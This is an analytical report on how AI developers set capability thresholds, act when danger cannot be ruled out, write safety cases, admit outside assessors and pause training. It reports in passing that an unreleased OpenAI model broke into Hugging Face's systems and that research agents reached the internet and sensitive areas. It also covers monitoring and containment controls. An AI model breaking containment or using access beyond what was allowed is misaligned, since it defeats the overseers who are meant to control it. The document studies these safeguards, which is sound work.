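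Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, worry that AI developers could repeat this "paper safety". They object that existing AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because it passed the final tests. A proper case would begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model, which would give a reviewer much more to check than final scores. But this advice is harder to follow for AI than for engines, because nobody knows in advance which training choices will produce a safe model.

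The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for developers' thinking, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his objection applies to cases written at the end.

An influential paper by AI researchers recommended having a second team argue that the system is dangerous, and reviewing this "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history doesn't seem a strong reason against the idea. A team whose job is to find defeaters has less reason than the developer to stop looking, and such a team would have been useful for the Nimrod.

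Mowshowitz has a related worry about Claim 7. Proof that eight listed dangers are under control is evidence about unlisted ones only if the eight are a fair sample. If Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind, it probably handles them best. A reviewer could test this by thinking of a ninth danger and checking whether the existing defences would stop it.

### What outsiders can check

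Cotra's more basic objection, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who confirmed that a risk was "low" would be confirming a judgement with no agreed meaning. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but writes in a personal capacity.

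She would rather have outside investigators generate evidence than check claims, and she wants them to publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists with no stake in a company's success could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see whether an evaluator had been too friendly. She admits that perfect transparency is impossible, since companies have secrets to protect and investigators have limited time.

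Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks later, says the company won't publish everything because some of its evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, and METR publishes its conclusions and whatever evidence it can. Anthropic also says evaluators should be independent, for example by holding no equity in the company.

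The first results came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is the situation Cotra wanted to avoid. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

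Even full publication would not have settled the matter. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR had also used its access to check a section of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the top claim, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It left a sub-claim open because it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a result of AI doing the research. A reader told only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss this warning.

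The value of an outside verdict thus depends heavily on what the auditor could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is. The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and rely less on its unverified claims. At the highest, they check continuously and could detect deliberate deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

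Under such a scale, two auditors could both agree with a rating of "low" but give a board very different amounts of assurance. One might have read only the company's report, as Jurkovic and colleagues had, while the other had the same access as an employee.

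## How developers act when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Few developers have published a full safety case for a model. Most have followed a simpler rule of testing each model against a capability threshold and adding stronger safeguards if the model has reached it. But since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied the stronger safeguards without finding that a model had reached a threshold, because they could not rule it out.

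Ruling out a threshold means showing, to the standard the policy sets, that a model has not reached it. If a policy requires this, an inconclusive test has the same consequence as one showing that the model has reached the threshold. That consequence is usually extra filters and tighter security, so the developer can often still release the model.

### From preset tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. All of the company's models were then at level 2 or below, and the policy included tests for deciding when a model needed level 3. A model reached the threshold for autonomous action if it passed half of a fixed list of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least 10% of attempts. A model below the threshold stayed at level 2, so its required safeguards didn't change until a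 test gave a positive sign of danger.

Version 1 partly made up for this with a safety margin. Anthropic planned to test a model again each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the test's threshold so that a model at the threshold would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model just under the threshold would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous.

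Outsiders can easily check whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark, but fixed tests stop being useful as models improve. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has retired both tests it used for an earlier cybersecurity threshold because its models had saturated them.

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, dropped the fixed pass marks. Anthropic now had to argue that each notably more capable model was far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists what the argument had to include:

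- a compelling case that Anthropic had identified the most likely and most serious routes to harm
- strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and that low scores did not come from a faulty test
- a demonstration that researchers could not draw out the ability with the resources of a realistic attacker, using versions of the model without its safety training
- informal forecasts of how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests

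If Anthropic could not make the case that a model had not surpassed a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has the same wording. The company then had to apply the level 3 safeguards and assess the model again to confirm that it did not need level 4. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted that there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule this out.

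This gave Anthropic a better reason to test well, because any doubt left by a poor test now triggered the stronger safeguards. But version 2 did not specify how unlikely it had to be that a model was over the threshold. Anthropic also judged whether it had met its own burden of proof, since the final decision belonged to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy.

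Anthropic would consider both of its thresholds on automating AI research ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Like any test easier than the dangerous task, this one stops being useful once models pass it. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it relied partly on asking its own staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher.

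### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first acted on this kind of doubt on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to use them. In one uplift trial, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. Anthropic judged this roughly 2.5-fold increase too close to its level of concern to rule out that the model had passed the threshold. It said it had not determined whether the model had done so, and called the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

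The trial was too small to settle much by itself. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, raised the average score to 42%, give or take 11 points. That is 1.7 times the score without a model, with a range from 0.8 to 4.4. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at level 2. Because the two ranges overlap heavily, Anthropic must have relied on other tests and on judgement when it treated the models differently.

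The level 3 safeguards included more than 100 security measures, many of them to stop people stealing the model's weights, and filters that blocked help with such weapons. The filters covered a narrow set of topics, so most users would rarely notice them.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its requirements for level 3 security. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required protection against theft by "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it. The exclusion may be reasonable, because defending against a company's own engineers is very hard. But a promise to treat a model as dangerous whenever danger cannot be ruled out is worth less if the company can redefine the required safeguards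 a week before it needs them.

### ChatGPT agent and a lasting precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no general rule like Anthropic's for doubtful cases. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. An internal committee reviews the test results and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed one, or needs deeper research. If the automated test results stay below preset levels, the committee may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI also promised to start work on safeguards when a model appeared likely to cross one. But the framework has no rule for classifying a model while the deeper research is under way.

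In practice, OpenAI did the same as Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it was taking this precaution although it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had announced in June that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, so it had already begun to strengthen its safeguards.

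The biology question was still open fourteen months later. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skill on GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High".

| Test | Preset level | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
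| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This choice determined the result of the third test, where it added 16 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI also suspects that the third and fourth tests have become too easy. On the other two tests, the model scored well above the level for one and below the level for the other.

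OpenAI says laboratory uplift studies may eventually change its conclusion. But with safeguards already in place, it has little reason to hurry, and the precautionary label could last for years. That is acceptable for safety, but it leaves the public unsure whether the most widely used models can help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI was less demanding about the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the preset thresholds on all four of the newer tests for that level, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Most of the gaps were wide. On one test, the best score was 0.45 and the threshold was 0.75. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says that three of them were difficult to set. Under Anthropic's version 2, OpenAI would also have had to argue that the tests covered the most likely routes to harm, and to forecast whether scores might rise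 before the next round of tests.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra also raised the question of the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which no OpenAI model had reached. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

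On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in May 2026 it was still describing the existing framework as the foundation of its approach.

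OpenAI continued some work on Astra, but it paused the internal uses that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. This pause was also a response to a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while smaller ones continued. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

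If the new monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

It is debatable whether this complied with the framework. On a strict reading, a company that cannot rule out the Critical level should halt development. On a more lenient reading, the halt applies only to a model that has reached the level, and a model forecast to reach it needs only extra safeguards during development. The wording favours the lenient reading. Either way, OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding whether it had met it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company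 was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training.

On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating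 system from an ordinary user account.

The threshold refers to many critical systems, but OpenAI describes successes against only a few, so it had to infer the rest. Given that doubt, it chose the stricter classification.

OpenAI released the model two days later, arguing that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters were in place to catch what it didn't refuse, and only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. But the framework doesn't specify how much protection is sufficient. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that for safeguards against misuse it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

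### Alarms set below the danger level

A developer that waits until it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability may have to build its safeguards in a hurry. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this with alert thresholds. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a serious risk without extra protection. The company's tests raise an alert at a lower level, when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

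Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alert in the spring of 2025. A model would reach the critical level if its help could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to about a tenth. Google concluded that the model had not reached this level, but that a revised version might within a few months. The company sped up its work on safeguards and kept the model available.

The margin should depend on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. If an ability doubles every four months and tests are six months apart, it can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the alert should go off at about 35% of the critical level, or lower to allow for measurement error. If the ability doubled every two months, it could grow eightfold, and the alert would have to go off at 12.5%. Many harmless models would then trigger it, and staff might stop taking it seriously. Testing every month would be better,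 because the alert could then be set at about 71%.

OpenAI has sometimes prepared by assuming that a threshold is near. In December, a brief Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "High" risk. Two months later, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It seems to have had much less notice with Astra, since the tests that raised the question of whether the model had reached the Critical level took place only days before the August announcement.

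### Why the safeguards matter more than the doubt

If good safeguards already exist, a developer loses little by assuming that a model has a dangerous ability it cannot rule out. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1, and that a model with the dangerous ability would do harm of 100 without filters. Filters reduce the benefit by 0.05 because they use computing power and block some legitimate requests. The table gives the expected value of releasing the model, compared with 0 for withholding it.

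| Chance that the model has the ability | No filters | Filters that stop 90% of the harm | Filters that stop 99% of the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5% | −4.00 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 30% | −29.00 | −2.05 | 0.65 |
| 100% | −99.00 | −9.05 | −0.05 |

Either kind of filter is worth adding once the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is above about 0.06%. A developer that has filters ready should therefore switch them on without spending months on that question. With the better filters, the developer could release the model even if the chance were 90%.

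With the weaker filters, the developer should withhold the model once the chance is above 9.5%. At 30%, the decision depends on which filters the developer has. Finding that out can be as hard as measuring the dangerous ability, as the unnoticed gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors showed. Version 2.2 also put the burden of proof on Anthropic at this second stage. If the company could not show that its level 3 safeguards were adequate, it had to restrict both the release and the training of more capable models.

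The approach also requires a higher level of safeguards to exist. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to rule out the need for level 4 whenever it moved a model to level 3, but left most of the level 4 safeguards for a future update. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out that a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme, it would have had to apply safeguards that it had not yet defined. Anthropic replaced this version in 2026 with a third, which the next section covers. OpenAI's framework had the same gap at the Critical level, where it called for halting development.

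A developer has the most to lose by acting on doubt at that point, because it can no longer just add a filter that most customers won't notice. It may have to stop training, or keep a finished model off the market while it invents new protections. This gives it a strong incentive to decide that it can rule out the model having reached the threshold after all, and both companies' policies leave the final decision to the developer.

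## What developers require before they release a model

Once a developer treats a model as having a dangerous ability, it has to show that filters, monitoring and security keep the risk from that ability low enough. Anthropic rewrote its rules for this in February 2026, and OpenAI published new ones in September and November. Both companies describe the arguments they want and who reviews them, but are much vaguer about how convincing an argument has to be.

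### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Anthropic used to call its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3, published on 24 February, drops that language, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy (Anthropic, 2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, separates what every leading developer ought to be able to argue from what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do.

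| Threshold | The "strong argument" every developer should make | What Anthropic itself plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present level 3 ones |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | The same, even for well-funded teams | Similar safeguards over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on early detection |
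| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its risk reports |
| Automated research | No user or insider gets significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and risk reports |

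The policy never defines a "strong argument". It sets a higher standard in the last row, where analyses of threats from AI systems should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and address whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.

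Anthropic commits most firmly where safeguards already exist. It expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and on misaligned models, but does not guarantee that it will. It says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk from automated research.

The policy also commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company assesses every listed danger, rates the overall risk and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic can release models between reports, but it separately analyzes any that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.

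A promise to keep risk at an acceptable level sets an upper limit on risk, even if nobody has put a number on it, whereas a promise to explain why benefits justify risks sets none, because a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. The lack of a limit isn't unreasonable in itself, since the expected-cost rule, which compares the harm of a false clearance with the benefit lost through a false hold, doesn't set one either. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish figures for the probability, the harm or the benefit, and a company can easily overrate the benefits of its own product.

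Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company can go ahead. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

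### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed standard

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued without them, it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

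A second reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The company now has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, which should make its reports more honest.

One objection is that a developer should face serious consequences for missing a standard. Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have attracted far more attention than a report in which the company calls the risk too high and then defends going ahead. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adopting the new reports.

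They came to view the change more favourably, partly because the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, in which case it gave up a promise it would probably have broken. But the old policy had Anthropic start from strong safeguards and argue for weakening them, while the new one has it start from weaker safeguards and strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This change of default matters most when the evidence about rivals is unclear.

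The new policy also handles doubt about automated research differently. Version 2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Version 3.4 counts the automated-research threshold as met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends well below a doubling, version 2 would have favoured treating the threshold as crossed, while version 3.4 leaves it uncrossed until Anthropic determines otherwise.

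### When rivals would do the harm anyway

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a release adds to what other companies' models already create. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, releasing another may add little risk. The argument is legitimate, but it is easy to apply it to a release's risks and not to its benefits.

A developer that subtracts the harm its rivals would cause anyway should also subtract the benefit they would provide. Suppose a false clearance is 99 times as bad as a false hold, so a developer can accept at most a 1% chance that its model is unsafe. A rival then releases a similar model, and 90% of the harm would now happen anyway. The harm from a false clearance falls from 99 to 9.9, and the largest acceptable chance rises to about 9%. But users can presumably get most of the benefit from the rival's model too. If they can get 90% of it, the benefit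 lost through a false hold falls from 1 to 0.1, and the limit returns to 1%.

Anthropic's argument therefore depends on benefits that a rival would not supply, mainly its own safety research and its influence on policy. These benefits may be real, and they may even grow if its rivals are careless. But outsiders have no good way to measure them, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in estimating them highly.

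Marginal reasoning can also lead to disaster when every company uses it, even if each one reasons correctly. If five companies sell interchangeable models and an attacker needs only one, withdrawing any single model prevents almost nothing, though withdrawing all five might prevent the attack. The baseline can rise over time. If each release is allowed to increase the existing risk by a tenth, 24 releases at that limit will multiply the risk nearly tenfold.

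The policy sets conditions on this argument. If Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly on grounds of marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgement, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

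This is a real extra hurdle because it lets people outside management refuse. The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. The hurdle is weakened because management drafts the report, and so makes the first judgment about whether marginal risk played a major role or only a supporting one.

### Promises that depend on competitors

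An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do if it learns certain things about its rivals. Its first two commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
| --- | --- |
| "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead |
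| "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's policy sets a standard of proof for the facts that would trigger an obligation, so doubt about competitors makes the obligation less likely to apply. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the policy's scenarios applies. Competitors keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret, so the evidence may often be inconclusive. If it is, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply.

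None of the commitments to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor either, which is the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that isn't a promise outsiders can hold it to. The delay in the first row can end when Anthropic makes the case for safety or when a rival catches up.

### Reviews at OpenAI

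Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, management makes the decision, as at Anthropic. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Google DeepMind's 2025 arrangements gave its internal safety councils a comparable role, in which they could review and approve the response when a model set off an alert.

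OpenAI added requirements for training in September 2026, saying that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training, so a run could satisfy them and still produce a model that OpenAI would refuse to release.

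*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The safety case must cover training the model to behave well, containing it in a closed environment, and monitoring it. A colleague from outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

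The dissenting report resembles the proposal for a second team that argues the system is dangerous. The vetoes partly make up for the lack of a stated standard of proof. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and act independently. At least one would veto a flawed run 94% of the time, whereas a majority vote would stop it 65% of the time. However, if each reviewer also wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, the veto rule blocks 27% of them, compared with about 3% under a majority vote.

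Real reviewers read the same document and work for the same chief executive, so the protection is probably smaller. OpenAI also plans to count safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run. That gives them a reason to take the argument seriously, but may also discourage them from finding their own mistakes in it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the reviews to the whole life of a model. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During research, the main task is to contain the model. OpenAI tests its alignment before staff use it more widely, and monitors it closely afterwards. For a public release, the safeguards also have to withstand misuse by a very large number of people.

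The company had already applied part of this to GPT-6 Astra. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes an alignment evaluation that the model had to go through before wider internal use. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also says the company will slow or stop when going ahead would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". Under that commitment, OpenAI slows or stops if it finds the risk unacceptable, whereas under the training guidelines it needs an argument before work continues. The two rules would treat an inconclusive safety case differently, and reviewers seem to be left to judge for themselves how sure they have to be.

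It is also unclear who combines the evidence on different dangers. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that, at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Nobody disputes that separate people are responsible for separate dangers. This could work well for each danger alone, but someone still has to notice when two modest problems add up to a serious one.

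### Pauses and what ends them

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows what a company does by default when it isn't satisfied with the evidence. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI announced the pause on the same day as its training guidelines, citing reports of AI agents that had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

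The known changes since then concern how OpenAI contains its models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. If these changes ended the pause, the company resumed because it trusted its containment more, without having to show that the model had become more trustworthy. Better containment is a sensible reason to resume training, since researchers can't fix a model they aren't allowed to run, but it would be a weak reason to release a model, because a public product has to work outside that containment.

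The September guidelines also say that a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alarm within a set time. A manager would have to act to keep the run going, which makes it harder for a doubtful run to continue through neglect. If reviewers discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on that safety case.

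On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, and it delayed training from November to January to improve both (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

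Anthropic did not delay training in response to an incident. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a date for reviewing the evidence again, and an inconclusive result could prolong the delay. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and the condition doesn't specify how much progress is enough. The condition for the release pause is even looser, since "keeping up" could mean almost anything.

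Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Because the wait has a fixed length, Anthropic needs no evidence to end it. The wait is useful only if someone uses the time to look for problems and can extend it after finding one.

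These measures complicate the argument for version 3. Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic slowed down alone for six weeks, even though Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Sceptics who thought the company would never do this were too pessimistic, but a six-week delay sacrifices much less than an indefinite halt, so it is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if its safeguards needed another year.

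Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors didn't seem to mind the pause, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had been on the market for less than two weeks. Nolan also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is harder to reverse than an announcement, and is probably better evidence that the company is serious about the pause.

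OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more explicit condition for slowing down, which Jared Kaplan (2026) summarises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A company that couldn't show it had reached the milestone would have to wait, which makes this closer to a burden of proof than either company's current rules. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to work on shared measures but thinks text prediction has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so companies could presumably stay under a limit by putting more effort into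 that stage.

### What outside assessors can see, publish and decide

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic voluntarily committed to "embedded evaluators with employee-like access", and METR already has a team there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab). The four organisations assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

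OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment on its premises and can talk to employees. The company's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, with time set aside for responsible disclosure. The length of that time matters because if assessors have to wait a month before publishing a serious concern and the model comes out in a fortnight, the public will learn of the concern too late to influence the release.

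Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on companies like it for all their income. Between them, the reviewers see the entire report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They publish any disagreements with the report, and say whether the redactions are justified and whether any of the hidden material bears on those disagreements.

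These outside reviewers' criticism can embarrass Anthropic, but they can't block a release. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within a further 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would let the directors read the criticism first.

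Assessors at OpenAI appear to have no veto either, since the vetoes in its training guidelines belong to its own senior staff. One argument for keeping it that way while companies choose their own assessors is that a company whose assessors could block a profitable release would have a strong reason to invite lenient ones. Assessors who used the power might also not be invited back. A veto would be safer with someone the company could neither select nor dismiss.

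## Who bears the burden under AI law and current proposals

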